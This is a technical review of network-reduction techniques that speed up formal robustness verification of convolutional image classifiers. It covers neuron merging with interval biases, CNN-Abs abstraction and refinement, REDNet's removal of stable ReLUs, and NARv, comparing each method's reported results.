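Photographs often contain large areas of nearly the same colour, such as a blue sky or the red face of a stop sign. Ladner and Althoff argue that a convolutional network turns such areas into groups of neurons with similar values, which a verifier can merge. Their program builds a new reduced network for every input set. They published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2025, but the experimental figures that follow come from the April 2024 preprint and may differ in places from the journal's.

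### Similar neighbours under a shared kernel

Take a single row of pixels and a kernel $k_1, \dots, k_f$. Neighbouring outputs have the same bias, which cancels in their difference:

$$y_{i+1} - y_i = \sum_{m=1}^{f} k_m\,(x_{i+m} - x_{i+m-1}).$$

If neighbouring pixels under the two windows differ by at most $d$, the outputs differ by at most $d$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and a ReLU never increases this difference. In a uniform area, $d$ is 0, so all the outputs of a channel are equal there. Ladner and Althoff call this the preservation of neighbourhood.

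The argument depends on weight sharing, because in a locally connected layer a uniform area can produce a different value at each position.

Neighbouring values become less similar in deeper layers because a window near the border of a uniform area reaches beyond it. A uniform patch of 10 × 10 pixels gives 8 × 8 equal outputs after one layer of 3 × 3 filters and 4 × 4 after three. In the toy network, the first three pixels are all 0.8, but $r_1$ is 0 and $r_2$ is 0.6 because the window of $r_2$ reaches the dark side.

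### Static and dynamic buckets

This all applies to a single image, but a verifier has to cover a set of images, so Ladner and Althoff compare the neurons' ranges over that set. For a value $y$ and a tolerance $\delta$, a merge bucket contains the neurons of a layer whose entire range lies between $y - \delta$ and $y + \delta$. A neuron can only belong to a bucket if its range is at most $2\delta$ wide.

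Static buckets fix $y$ at the values the activation function approaches for extreme inputs. These are 0 and 1 for the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$, −1 and 1 for tanh, and 0 for ReLU. Dynamic buckets take the centre of each neuron's range as a possible $y$. The program keeps the buckets disjoint and uses only those with more than one neuron. Clustering could also form the buckets, but using the centres keeps the extra work proportional to the number of neurons.

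In the toy network, $r_1$ and $r_4$ have the range [0, 0.2], and $r_2$ and $r_3$ have [0.4, 0.8]. With a tolerance of 0.1, there is one dynamic bucket, at 0.1, and it contains $r_1$ and $r_4$. Merging them gives

$$z_1 - z_2 = [0,\ 0.2] - r_3 \in [-0.8,\ -0.2],$$

which is the exact range and proves the property. The merger has also removed both unstable ReLUs. With a tolerance of 0.2, a second bucket takes $r_2$ and $r_3$ as well. No neurons remain, the scores have the ranges that interval arithmetic gives, and the proof fails.

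The successful merger joins two neurons at opposite ends of the row that have no pixel in common. In the earlier example, merging the neighbours $r_2$ and $r_3$, which are equal on the unperturbed image, made the proof fail.

### Choosing the tolerance

It is hard to predict how many neurons a given tolerance will remove. The program therefore starts with a target share of neurons to keep and searches for a matching tolerance. It first tries 0.1 and multiplies it by ten until no more than the target share remains. Then it narrows the tolerance down by repeated halving.

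As printed, this search may never end. A ReLU that is never active has the range [0, 0], so it fits into a bucket at any tolerance. If 60% of a layer's ReLUs are inactive, no tolerance leaves 80% of the layer, so a program needs another stopping rule.

The first attempt at a proof keeps only a very small share of the neurons. After each failure the program raises the share, until at 100% it uses the original network. The procedure therefore finds every proof that the same verifier would find without reduction, but it can take longer. Suppose each attempt takes time proportional to the share kept, and the attempts keep 10, 20, 40, 80 and 100%. An image verified on the first attempt takes a tenth of the original time, and one that needs all five attempts takes 2.5 times as long. If every image belongs to one of these two groups, the procedure saves time only when more than 62.5% are verified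 on the first attempt.

### Looking one layer ahead

The program must compute the neurons' ranges before it can merge them. It encloses the current zonotope in a box and sends only the box through the next linear layer and its activation, because merging is meant to avoid the computation of sending the zonotope through the full layer. For a convolution, the box takes one pass for the centre and one for the radius, instead of one for every generator. The resulting ranges determine the buckets. The program then deletes the merged neurons and sends the zonotope itself through what remains of the layer.

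Ladner and Althoff describe these ranges as tight because the box covers only one step. That is true in the first layer, where the input set is usually already a box. Deeper in the network, the box loses dependencies that the zonotope has kept, as it did for $r_1 + r_3$ in the toy network, and merging a neuron puts this looser range into the interval bias. The first version of the paper, *Specification-Driven Neural Network Reduction for Scalable Formal Verification*, intersected the box with a second estimate to tighten it, but the later algorithm omits this step.

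Ladner and Althoff write in that version that the method "degenerates to pure interval arithmetic" if all neurons of a layer fall into buckets, and that the intervals are very narrow by construction. Narrow intervals can still grow quickly over several layers, as they did when CROWN-IBP failed on the ordinarily trained ConvSuper network.

### Compressing the image first

The merging rule applies only to hidden layers, so it leaves all the input pixels in place. To reduce these as well, Ladner and Althoff put two convolution layers with a ReLU between them in front of the network. The filters have size 1 × 1 and copy each colour channel unchanged. The ReLU also changes nothing, provided that the input set is cut off at 0 for dark pixels so that no pixel value is negative. The extended network computes the same function as the original, but the image now also appears in a hidden layer, where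 the program can merge its pixels.

Ladner and Althoff give the example of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck with a perturbation radius of 0.01, where 21 dynamic buckets contain all 3,072 pixel values. Showing only one value per bucket reduces the number of different colours in the picture from 983 to 178, and in a photograph of a horse from 891 to 142. They describe the truck example as compression into a 21-dimensional space, with error bounds that make the compression sound.

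Both added layers are identities, so the merging rule gives each output pixel an interval bias equal to that pixel's own range. When all 3,072 values are in buckets, no neurons remain in the hidden layer and the interval biases reproduce the original box exactly. The calculation uses neither the number 21 nor the 178 colours.

The saving comes from using fewer generators. An input zonotope normally has one generator for each pixel, but the merged pixels reach the first convolution as intervals. If the program combines the second added layer with that convolution, only the neurons that remain after the next merger need a generator for this noise.

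In exchange, the verifier no longer tracks which outputs share a pixel. If all six pixels of the toy network become interval biases, DeepZ's relaxation still proves the property, with the same upper bound of −0.2. But its range for $r_1 + r_3$ grows from [0.4, 0.9] to [0.3, 1.0], because the shared pixel $x_3$ no longer partly cancels.

Ladner and Althoff tested the compression on a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid activations from the ERAN benchmarks. On average, 28 of the 784 inputs remained, and the total time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. Elsewhere they give 3.76 seconds for verifying ERAN's original convolutional network, so the speed-up is a factor of between 4.8 and 5.9. This speed-up includes the effect of merging in the later layers, and they give no separate time for the compression.

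### Results on convolutional networks

In all the image experiments, Ladner and Althoff averaged their results across 100 correctly classified test images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They used the MATLAB toolbox CORA with zonotopes, on an Intel i7-11800H processor at 2.3 GHz with 64 GB of memory.

On the sigmoid network just mentioned, static buckets merged hardly any neurons. Dynamic buckets removed most of them, especially in the first activation layer, and the images were still verifiable. The first version of the paper reports that about 30 of 3,000 neurons remained in this layer at a perturbation radius of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.005. In the later experiments, with the tolerance equal to the perturbation radius, ERAN's ReLU network also stayed small in the deeper layers, but the number of remaining neurons in the sigmoid and tanh networks rose again with depth.

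The Marabou benchmark has three CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolution layers and three fully connected layers. At a perturbation radius of 0.01, the automatic procedure kept about 10% of the neurons on average. If this average includes all 100 images, at most about ten of them can have ended with the full network, because each of those counts as 100% of neurons kept.

The largest network comes from the Cifar2020 benchmark and has up to 32,768 neurons in a layer. Ladner and Althoff reduced it for radii of 0.001 and 0.01 and found that the radius made less difference in the later layers. They report neither a proof rate nor a running time for this network, so the experiment shows only that the reduction itself works at that size.

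Their most detailed figures are for two fully connected MNIST networks with six layers of 200 neurons and static buckets:

| Radius | Tolerance | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: proofs kept | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: proofs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 33% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.002 | 0.005 | 35% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |

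"Proofs kept" is the number of images verified on the reduced network divided by the number verified on the original. The tolerance hardly affects the number of neurons in the ReLU network, because most of the merged neurons are inactive and fit into the bucket anyway.

Raising the tolerance can remove fewer neurons and preserve fewer proofs. In the first version of the paper, where dynamic buckets were the default, Ladner and Althoff tested the ReLU network at a radius of 0.001. A tolerance of 0.1 kept 58% of the neurons and 4% of the proofs, while a tolerance of 0.0001 kept 39% of the neurons and all of the proofs. They later attributed this to merging too much in the early layers, which widens the ranges in later layers, so fewer neurons there qualify for merging.

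### What similarity contributes

According to the paper, these reductions work because neighbouring pixels are similar. The merging rule gives reason to doubt this, because the interval bias depends only on the weights and the ranges, not on the bucket's value $y$. The error is the same whether the merged neurons all lie near 0.3 or are spread from 0 to 1. The rule could even replace a single neuron without merging it with another.

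So the buckets only select which neurons to remove. Any neuron whose range has a radius of at most $\delta$ fits into a dynamic bucket centred on that range, and the program removes the neuron if at least one other shares the bucket. Requiring similarity in addition to a narrow range can therefore only reduce the number of removals.

In large layers, very few neurons lack a partner to merge with. For example, suppose an image of pure noise has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, each with a perturbation radius of 0.01, and the tolerance is 0.02. Two values can then share a bucket if their centres are at most 0.01 apart. If the program puts each value into an existing bucket wherever it fits, the bucket values are all more than 0.01 apart, so there are at most 100 buckets. At most 100 values can therefore be left without a partner, and the program removes at least 96.7% of the image, even though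 neighbouring pixels are similar only by chance.

In the first layer, the width of each neuron's range before the activation does not depend on the image. By the earlier rule for boxes, the range has a radius of $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the filter's absolute weights, except where the filter overlaps padding. The sigmoid shrinks the range further because its slope never exceeds ¼. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a sigmoid neuron therefore fits a tolerance of 0.005 whenever its filter's absolute weights add up to at most 20. If the network rescales the pixels first, the weights must include that factor. A filter with 16 weights stays within this limit unless their absolute values average more than 1.25. These narrow ranges explain much of why only about 30 of 3,000 neurons remained.

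The comparison of static and dynamic buckets doesn't show whether neighbours are alike. Static buckets fail on the sigmoid network because its neurons have values well away from 0 and 1. Dynamic buckets can be used for any value, so their success shows only that the ranges are narrow.

Uniform areas can still help indirectly. If a filter's output is clearly negative at one point in such an area, it is clearly negative throughout, and all the ReLUs there are inactive. The next layer then receives no variation from this part of the channel, so its ranges are narrower. The black background of MNIST digits may well have this effect. To measure what similarity adds, one could drop the requirement that a bucket contain several neurons, or shuffle the pixels of the test images. Ladner and Althoff report neither experiment.

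### Selecting neurons by the error they cause

Zhang and Xu use the same merging rule without any buckets. They give each neuron $j$ with the range $[l_j, u_j]$ a score, which is the width of its range times the sum of its absolute outgoing weights:

$$h_j = (u_j - l_j) \sum_i |w_{ij}| .$$

They remove every neuron whose score is at most a threshold, written $\tau$ here. (Both papers call their control parameter ρ, but for Ladner and Althoff it is the share of neurons kept.)

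The score is exactly the amount by which removing the neuron widens the next layer's interval biases, added up over all outputs. If $N$ is the set of removed neurons, the total width is

$$\sum_{j \in N} h_j \;\le\; \tau\,|N| .$$

Because the scores add up, removing the neurons with the lowest scores gives the smallest total for that number of neurons. Choosing by range alone can give a larger total. For example, a neuron with a range of width 0.02 and outgoing weights that sum to 30 causes an error of 0.6, while one with a range of width 0.04 and outgoing weights that sum to 5 causes an error of 0.2. A tolerance on the range would remove the first neuron before the second.

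In the toy network, the scores are 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Any threshold from 0.2 to below 0.8 removes $r_1$ and $r_4$, which is the merger that preserved the proof. Between convolutions with a stride of one, all neurons of a channel except those near the edge have the same outgoing weights, so the weights matter only when the rule compares neurons from different channels.

This choice minimises the total at the next layer, but it may not be the best choice for the property. For example, $r_4$ contributes only to $z_3$, so removing it cannot affect the comparison of $z_1$ with $z_2$, however wide its range is. The score doesn't reflect this because it weights all outputs equally.

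Zhang and Xu also obtain the ranges differently, by running CROWN on the network as reduced so far. This takes more computation than sending a box through one layer but usually gives tighter ranges. Removing an unstable ReLU can eliminate a binary factor from their hybrid zonotope.

### The comparison with α-CROWN

Zhang and Xu tested their method on two convolutional MNIST networks from ERAN, with 1,000 randomly chosen images. In each image, every pixel at or above a brightness threshold could take any value from 0 to a small percentage of full brightness, and the other pixels stayed fixed. They compared the method with α-CROWN in its default settings and ran the tests on a desktop with an Intel i5-11400F processor and 32 GB of memory.

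| Network | Brightness threshold | Highest new value | Proved, Zhang and Xu | Proved, α-CROWN | Seconds, Zhang and Xu | Seconds, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 245 | 1% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Small | 230 | 1.5% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Small | 200 | 5% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.75 | 0.59 |
| Large | 245 | 1% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Large | 230 | 1.5% | 80.5% | 80.4% | 1.42 | 0.41 |
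| Large | 200 | 5% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.60 | 0.66 |

In the hardest setting, the method proved 13 more images than α-CROWN on the small network, in about three times the time. On the large network, it proved 21 more in about five and a half times the time. In the easier settings, the two methods proved almost the same number of images.

These results provide little evidence about the merging. Removing neurons can only widen the output set, so the additional proofs must come from the more exact treatment of the ReLUs. Zhang and Xu do not report a run without the reduction, which would show how much time it saves and how many proofs it loses. α-CROWN alone is also a weaker competitor than α,β-CROWN, which can split the problem when the first bounds are too loose.

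### Ninety per cent in each layer

For their CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and Xu report a 90% reduction in each layer. The neurons that remained were:

| Layer | Original | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolution | 32,768 | 2,613 (8%) | 2,752 (8%) |
| 2, convolution | 8,192 | 251 (3%) | 513 (6%) |
| 3, convolution | 16,384 | 115 (0.7%) | 114 (0.7%) |
| 4, convolution | 4,096 | 176 (4%) | 113 (3%) |
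| 5, fully connected | 512 | 56 (11%) | 51 (10%) |
| 6, fully connected | 512 | 84 (16%) | 269 (53%) |

The claim is right for the convolution layers and for the network as a whole, which keeps 5% or 6% of its 62,464 hidden neurons. But it is wrong for the last layer, where 269 of the 512 neurons remain at a radius of 0.01, a reduction of 47%.

The fourth layer also oddly keeps fewer neurons at the larger radius (113) than at the smaller one (176). A larger radius can only widen the neurons' true ranges and raise their scores, so a fixed threshold should normally keep at least as many. Zhang and Xu don't state the threshold, and they may have used different thresholds or images for the two radii.

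They also give no proof rate for this network. The reduction and propagation together took 3.19 seconds on average, but that time means little without a proof rate, because a high enough threshold would remove every neuron even faster and prove nothing. The table does show that a selection rule can shrink the convolution layers of a network of this size to a few per cent of their neurons without considering whether neurons are neighbours or have similar values.

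### Larger radii, texture and new input sets

A larger perturbation radius widens every range, so fewer neurons can be merged at a given tolerance. In the fully connected ReLU network, the share of neurons kept nearly doubled, from 29% to 56%, when the radius rose from 0.001 to 0.005. Ladner and Althoff's image experiments use radii of at most 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 common in other tests. For difficult cases, they keep more neurons. In one example, the sigmoid network correctly classifies a handwritten 6, and the radius is 0.01. The output bounds tightened quickly as the share of neurons kept increased, and the proof succeeded when at least 30% were kept. However, if an image needs nearly all the neurons, the earlier attempts with fewer neurons only add to the running time.

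The noise example suggests that merging at the input hardly depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, so textured images, such as foliage or gravel, should not be a serious limit there. Texture could matter more in deeper layers, because strong contrasts activate more edge filters, and an active ReLU passes on the full width of its input range. Neither paper compares smooth images with textured ones.

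Each reduced network is valid only for its own input set, so proofs around 100 different photographs need 100 reductions. Each reduction takes little computation because of the look-ahead. Ladner and Althoff found that the total time depends mainly on the share of neurons kept. They also prove that a verifier can reuse a reduced network on any subset of its input set. For example, a network reduced for a radius of 0.01 also works for a radius of 0.005 around the same image.

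This helps verifiers that split a difficult input set into smaller ones. On one property of ACAS Xu, a single reduction kept 61% of the neurons for all the subsets, and the average time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. In another test, on a network that controls a quadrotor, Ladner and Althoff enlarged the set of possible states by a factor of 1.5 before reducing the network. The verifier could then use the reduced network for 60% of the remaining control steps and returned to the original for the rest.

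Reuse has a drawback when splitting should tighten the bounds. The interval biases keep the width that they had for the full set, however small the subset becomes. If we merge $r_2$ and $r_3$ in the toy network and then shrink the input set to the single unperturbed image, $r_1$ is exactly 0, but the two interval biases still give

$$z_1 - z_2 \in [0.4,\ 0.8] - [0.8,\ 1.6] = [-1.2,\ 0].$$

The range includes 0, so the verifier cannot verify even this one image, and splitting the input set further cannot help. It would have to reduce the original network again for the smaller set, where the ranges of $r_2$ and $r_3$ shrink to the single value 0.6 and merging causes no error.

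## Removing connections and stable neurons instead of merging

Ladner and Althoff's merging rule replaces a neuron with a range, and every later neuron that used it gets an independent copy of the error. Two kinds of reduction avoid these copies. CNN-Abs, by Ostrovsky and colleagues, cuts a neuron off from the layers before it but keeps the neuron. Stable-neuron removal deletes only ReLUs whose behaviour is already certain, so it causes no error.

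### Cutting neurons off from the image

CNN-Abs first computes a sound range for each neuron whose incoming connections it will delete. It then deletes those connections and treats each of these neurons as an extra input that can take any value in its range. Finally, it deletes every hidden neuron that no longer has a path to the output.

This is sound for the same reason as merging. On any permitted image, the new inputs can take the values that their neurons have in the original network, and the smaller network then produces the original output.

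In the toy network, cutting $r_2$ and $r_3$ gives two new inputs, each between 0.4 and 0.8. Since $r_2$ enters $z_1$ and $z_2$ with the same value, it cancels in the difference:

$$z_1 - z_2 = r_1 - r_3 \in [-0.8,\ -0.2].$$

This proves the property. Merging the same two neurons gave an upper bound of 0.2, and the proof failed.

How many earlier neurons disappear depends on how the layers are connected. Suppose that a fully connected layer follows the three outputs of the toy network, so that $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ become hidden neurons. $z_1$ uses $r_1$ and $r_2$, $z_2$ uses $r_2$ and $r_3$, and $z_3$ uses $r_3$ and $r_4$. Cutting some of them has these effects:

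| Neurons cut | ReLUs deleted | ReLUs deleted if every $z$ used every $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_3$ | $r_4$ | None |
| $z_2$ and $z_3$ | $r_3$, $r_4$ | None |
| $z_2$ | None | None |
| All three | All four | All four |

With local windows, cutting a group of neighbouring neurons also deletes every earlier neuron that feeds only that group. Over several layers, the deleted neurons form a cone. In a fully connected network, no earlier neuron can be deleted if even one neuron in the layer remains uncut. Even with local windows, a cut may not delete any earlier neurons. For example, cutting $z_2$ alone deletes none, because its neighbours also use both of its inputs.

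CNN-Abs starts with the most drastic cut, which covers every neuron in the deepest convolution or max pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it. In the smallest of the three networks that Ostrovsky and colleagues tested, this layer has 36 neurons, and the cut leaves only 40 of the network's 860 ReLUs, all in the fully connected part. The image then affects the result only through the ranges of those 36 neurons.

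### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

The smaller network may have unsafe outputs that the original lacks. When the solver finds one, CNN-Abs runs the original network on the pixel values from the solver's answer. If that output is also unsafe, the counterexample is real and the search ends. Otherwise it is spurious, and CNN-Abs restores some of the connections and tries again, a step called refinement.

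For example, let a filter with kernel (1, 0, 1) follow the first ReLU of the toy network, and let the property be that $r_1 + r_3$ stays below 0.9. The true maximum is 0.8, so the property holds. With all four ReLUs cut, the solver can set $r_1 = 0.2$ and $r_3 = 0.8$, which add to 1.0. It can return the unperturbed image with this assignment because the pixels no longer affect these values. The original network gives 0.6 on that image, so the counterexample is spurious.

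Restoring $r_1$ alone is not enough, because the solver can set $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_3 = 0.7$, which makes $r_1$ equal to 0.2, and still assign 0.8 to $r_3$. Once $r_3$ is also restored, both neurons depend on the same $x_3$, and an exact solver proves the property with $r_2$ and $r_4$ still cut.

Such partial repairs need little computation because the windows are local. In the smallest test network, restoring one of the 36 neurons brings back only its receptive field, which contains 40 ReLUs and nine earlier pooling windows. In a fully connected network, restoring one neuron would bring back every ReLU in the layers before it.

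If the solver is sound and complete, so is the whole procedure, because in the worst case it ends with the original network.

CNN-Abs ranks the cut neurons and restores those with the highest scores first. Ostrovsky and colleagues tried five scores:

- closeness to the centre of the layer
- the neuron's average value over the test images
- its value on the image under verification
- its average value over test images of the same class
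- a score that combines its averages for all the classes

None of the scores uses the spurious counterexample. They also rank neurons with large values highly, even though cutting a neuron whose value is large but nearly constant causes almost no error. On the unperturbed toy image, the third score ranks $r_2$ as high as $r_3$ and above $r_1$, although $r_2$ is unrelated to the property in the example.

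The choice of score made little difference in a test on 100 images. With the first ReLU layer cut, the five scores led to between 75 and 77 solved queries, and a random order led to 73. The average over images of the same class did best, so Ostrovsky and colleagues used it in their main experiment.

*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) compares other ways of choosing neurons to restore, on images that a reduced network classified differently from the original. A look-ahead method did better than rankings by gradients or by differences in value, but took about 4 seconds per image, while the rankings took 1 second or less. The paper also reports that reducing a network slightly too far and then restoring neurons for the relevant inputs worked better than a milder reduction from the start.

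### CNN-Abs against Marabou in 2022

Ostrovsky and colleagues trained three convolutional MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons. These totals include the 784 pixels and count each ReLU's input and output separately, so the largest network has only 1,712 ReLUs. For 100 images and three perturbation radii, they asked whether the class with the second-highest score could overtake the highest. A "no" therefore rules out only one of the nine other classes. They ran each of the 900 queries with Marabou alone and with CNN-Abs, which used Marabou as its solver, and allowed an hour per query.

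The table gives the number of queries solved out of 100, first by Marabou and then by CNN-Abs:

| Network | Neurons | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,719 | 100, 100 | 87, 94 | 71, 87 |
| B | 4,564 | 96, 97 | 51, 67 | 9, 22 |
| C | 4,636 | 76, 79 | 15, 22 | 1, 5 |

CNN-Abs solved 573 queries in total and Marabou solved 506. On the queries that both solved, CNN-Abs reduced the average running time by 15.7% and the median by 24.6%.

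The gain came almost entirely from properties that hold. CNN-Abs proved 526 of these, including 61 on which Marabou ran out of time. It found real counterexamples for 47 queries, but 33 of those required the full network. This is expected because once the whole layer is cut, the solver's pixel values have no connection to the unsafe output, so they give a real counterexample only by chance.

How the solved queries ended also tells us something about refinement:

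| Result | Initial bounds sufficed | All chosen neurons cut | Some restored | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property proved | 147 | 349 | 17 | 13 |
| Counterexample found | 0 | 9 | 5 | 33 |

Only 22 queries ended with a partly restored network, where local windows and the ranking matter most. In 349 of the proofs, CNN-Abs had cut the entire layer, which deletes just as much in a fully connected network. The experiment therefore supports replacing the convolutional part with good ranges, but provides little evidence that restoring it cone by cone helps. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that slow, gradual refinement is ineffective.

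### Removing ReLUs that never switch

A stable ReLU is either always inactive, with an output of 0, or always active, with an output equal to its input. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) used mixed-integer programming to find such neurons, then removed them to shrink a network without changing its output. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) made the search faster by checking all neurons with a single mixed-integer program.

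Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, use the same idea to prepare a network for verification. In their tool, REDNet, a ReLU has to be stable only on the verifier's input set, and many more ReLUs are stable there than over all possible images. Deciding stability exactly is NP-hard, so REDNet uses bounds from CROWN and keeps any ReLU that these bounds don't prove stable. The slower α-CROWN found only slightly more stable neurons.

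Inactive ReLUs can simply be deleted. Active ones take more work. In the notation of the merging rule, let $A$ be the set of active neurons in a layer and $v$ the values of the layer before. The active neurons contribute to the next layer

$$W_2[\cdot,A]\,\big(W_1[A,\cdot]\,v + b_1[A]\big) = M v + W_2[\cdot,A]\,b_1[A], \qquad M = W_2[\cdot,A]\,W_1[A,\cdot].$$

This is a linear function of $v$, so the active neurons could be replaced by direct connections that skip the layer. Many verifiers don't accept such connections. REDNet therefore sends the values through the layer in new neurons, one for each neuron of the next layer, and adds a constant $c$ that keeps them from becoming negative:

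$$M v = \mathrm{ReLU}(M v + c) - c .$$

For the toy property, let the only output be $z_1 - z_2$, which equals $r_1 - r_3$. The active neurons $r_2$ and $r_3$ together contribute $x_5 - x_3$, which lies between −0.8 and −0.4. With $c = 0.8$, the reduced network is

$$z_1 - z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_5 - x_3 + 0.8) - 0.8 .$$

It has two ReLUs instead of four because $r_4$ does not affect this output. It gives exactly the same result as the original on every permitted image, so an exact verifier again finds the range [−0.8, −0.2].

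Folding replaces a layer's active neurons with one neuron for each neuron in the next layer, so it makes the layer smaller only if there were more active neurons than that. If all three scores were outputs, it would turn two active neurons into three. REDNet therefore starts at the last hidden layer, which usually feeds only a few outputs, and works backwards. Earlier layers can still end up larger, because each layer keeps its own unstable neurons in addition to the ones that folding adds. With ten outputs and three hidden layers that each contain 100 unstable ReLUs, the reduced layers would have 310, 210 and 110 neurons, provided that each originally had enough active ReLUs.

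### What becomes of convolutions and shortcuts

REDNet converts every convolution to its unrolled matrix before reducing the network. The reduced layers are not convolutions, since each row of $M$, which combines the windows of two layers, depends on which neurons are active in that window.

Plain matrices take less memory after the reduction. A layer that connects 3,072 colour values to 3,000 neurons has about 9 million entries, or 37 MB at four bytes each, compared with 0.4 GB for the full matrix of the earlier layer with 32 filters. But Zhong and colleagues warn that a convolution may run faster than the plain layer that replaces it, which reduces the benefit.

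REDNet turns each shortcut in a residual network into extra neurons inside the layers that the shortcut skips. For example, if the shortcut carries a value $v$ between −1 and 3, an extra neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v + 1)$ and the next layer subtracts 1. If the shortcut carries the output of a ReLU, this constant is unnecessary. REDNet also converts layers that add, join or rearrange values into matrices. The result is an ordinary sequence of linear layers and ReLUs.

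All of this preserves the network's function in real arithmetic. Multiplying the matrices on a computer introduces rounding errors, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge but do not bound.

### Forty times smaller, two and a half times faster

Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet on 12 networks with about 30 robustness properties each, leaving out properties known to be false. On average, the reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs than the originals. The table shows results for some of the convolutional and residual networks. The times are α,β-CROWN's averages before and after the reduction, on properties for which both runs finished within 300 seconds.

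| Network | ReLUs before | ReLUs after | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvMed | 5,704 | 2,211 | 48.3 | 40.4 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,064 | 3,251 | 43.3 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 6,495 | 26.9 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet4b (residual) | 14,436 | 7,607 | 39.3 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Large (residual) | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 | 5.7 |

The reduction took at most 3.5 seconds on average for any network. The speed-ups are much smaller than the reductions. The last network shrinks by a factor of 40, but α,β-CROWN becomes only 2.5 times as fast. Deleting a stable ReLU saves only the arithmetic on its values, because a stable ReLU needs no case split or relaxation. The reduced network still contains all the unstable ReLUs, which make the search necessary.

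Across all 12 networks, α,β-CROWN became 1.52 times as fast on average and proved 346 properties instead of 335. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that considers several ReLUs together, proved 98 instead of 61. Of the 37 additional proofs, 21 were on the two CIFAR-100 networks, where it had run out of time on every property before the reduction. VeriNet, a complete verifier, proved 102 instead of 81, but 18 of the 21 additional proofs were on two convolutional networks whose original form it didn't support, so the simpler format helped it more than the smaller size did.

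Results on the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network can be roughly compared with those from merging. According to Zhong and colleagues, Ladner and Althoff reduced the network to 25% of its size at a radius of 0.001. REDNet reduced it to 10% at a radius of about 0.0078, without any error. Zhang and Xu kept about 6% of a network with the same number of neurons at a radius of 0.01, but their method introduces errors. The test images differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a large share of the neurons removed by merging could have been removed without losing precision.

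REDNet reduces the network once, before the search. When a verifier later splits the problem, more ReLUs become stable in each part. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a method that detects these stable neurons during the search and uses them while still verifying the original network.

### Undoing mergers and deletions

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, combine merging with deletion in a tool called NARv. Like Elboher and colleagues, they ensure that every change can only raise the network's single output. But they sort neurons only by whether raising them raises or lowers that output, so preparing the network at most doubles its size instead of quadrupling it.

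NARv can merge two neurons of the same class by the weight rule described earlier, or "freeze" a neuron. Freezing replaces the neuron with its upper bound if increasing its value increases the output, and with its lower bound otherwise. In the toy network with $r_1 - r_3$ as the output, freezing both neurons gives the exact upper bound, 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

After a spurious counterexample, NARv splits merged neurons or restores frozen ones. It compares each neuron's true value on the counterexample with the value that replaced it, and undoes the step with the largest difference first. It repeats this until the counterexample is gone. The order matters for soundness because a merger in one layer changes the weights used by a later merger in the next layer. NARv therefore records the dependencies between steps and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

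On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a radius of 0.03, NARv with Marabou solved all 25 problems in an average of 972 seconds. Marabou alone solved 22 and averaged 7,085 seconds. At a radius of 0.02, where the problems were easier, NARv with Marabou took 65% longer than Marabou alone. All the tested networks were fully connected. Liu and colleagues note that one could first convert a convolutional network into a fully connected one, but they leave to future work methods that exploit the convolutional structure.

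### Structure, precision and other verifiers

The three tools differ in what they preserve:

| Tool | Convolution structure | Precision | Other verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Abs | Deletes convolutions or writes them as ordinary weighted sums | Loses relations between cut neurons until it restores them | Any that accept the extra inputs and return counterexamples |
| REDNet | Replaces convolutions with plain matrices | Same outputs on the whole input set, apart from rounding | Any for sequential, fully connected ReLU networks |
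| NARv | Not tested on convolutions | Raises the output until it undoes enough steps | Any sound verifier that returns counterexamples |

None of these methods gives the next verifier a convolutional network. CNN-Abs comes closest, because the connections it keeps have their original weights. A program could compute a restored cone with the shared filter, although CNN-Abs does not.

All three methods give the verifier ordinary weights and biases, whereas merging by values produces interval biases, which a verifier must specifically support. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* points out that the reduced networks from CORA, the toolbox that Ladner and Althoff use, do not have a standard network structure. REDNet saves its result in ONNX, a file format that most verifiers read. Zhong and colleagues propose running REDNet before the other reductions,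 which would then have to introduce errors only for the neurons that remain.

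## How large a convolutional network can be verified

The largest network in the REDNet experiments had 286,820 ReLUs. VGG16 has about 13.5 million in its convolution layers alone, so a verifier that handles it must avoid storing most of what a zonotope would normally contain. Whether the verifier then finds a proof depends more on the input set and how the network was trained than on the network's size.

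### Memory for one set

When every value of a CIFAR-10 image varies, the zonotope's generators take up 403 MB after the earlier layer with 32 filters, at four bytes per number. If a tenth of the layer's ReLUs are unstable, the generators they add take up another 430 MB.

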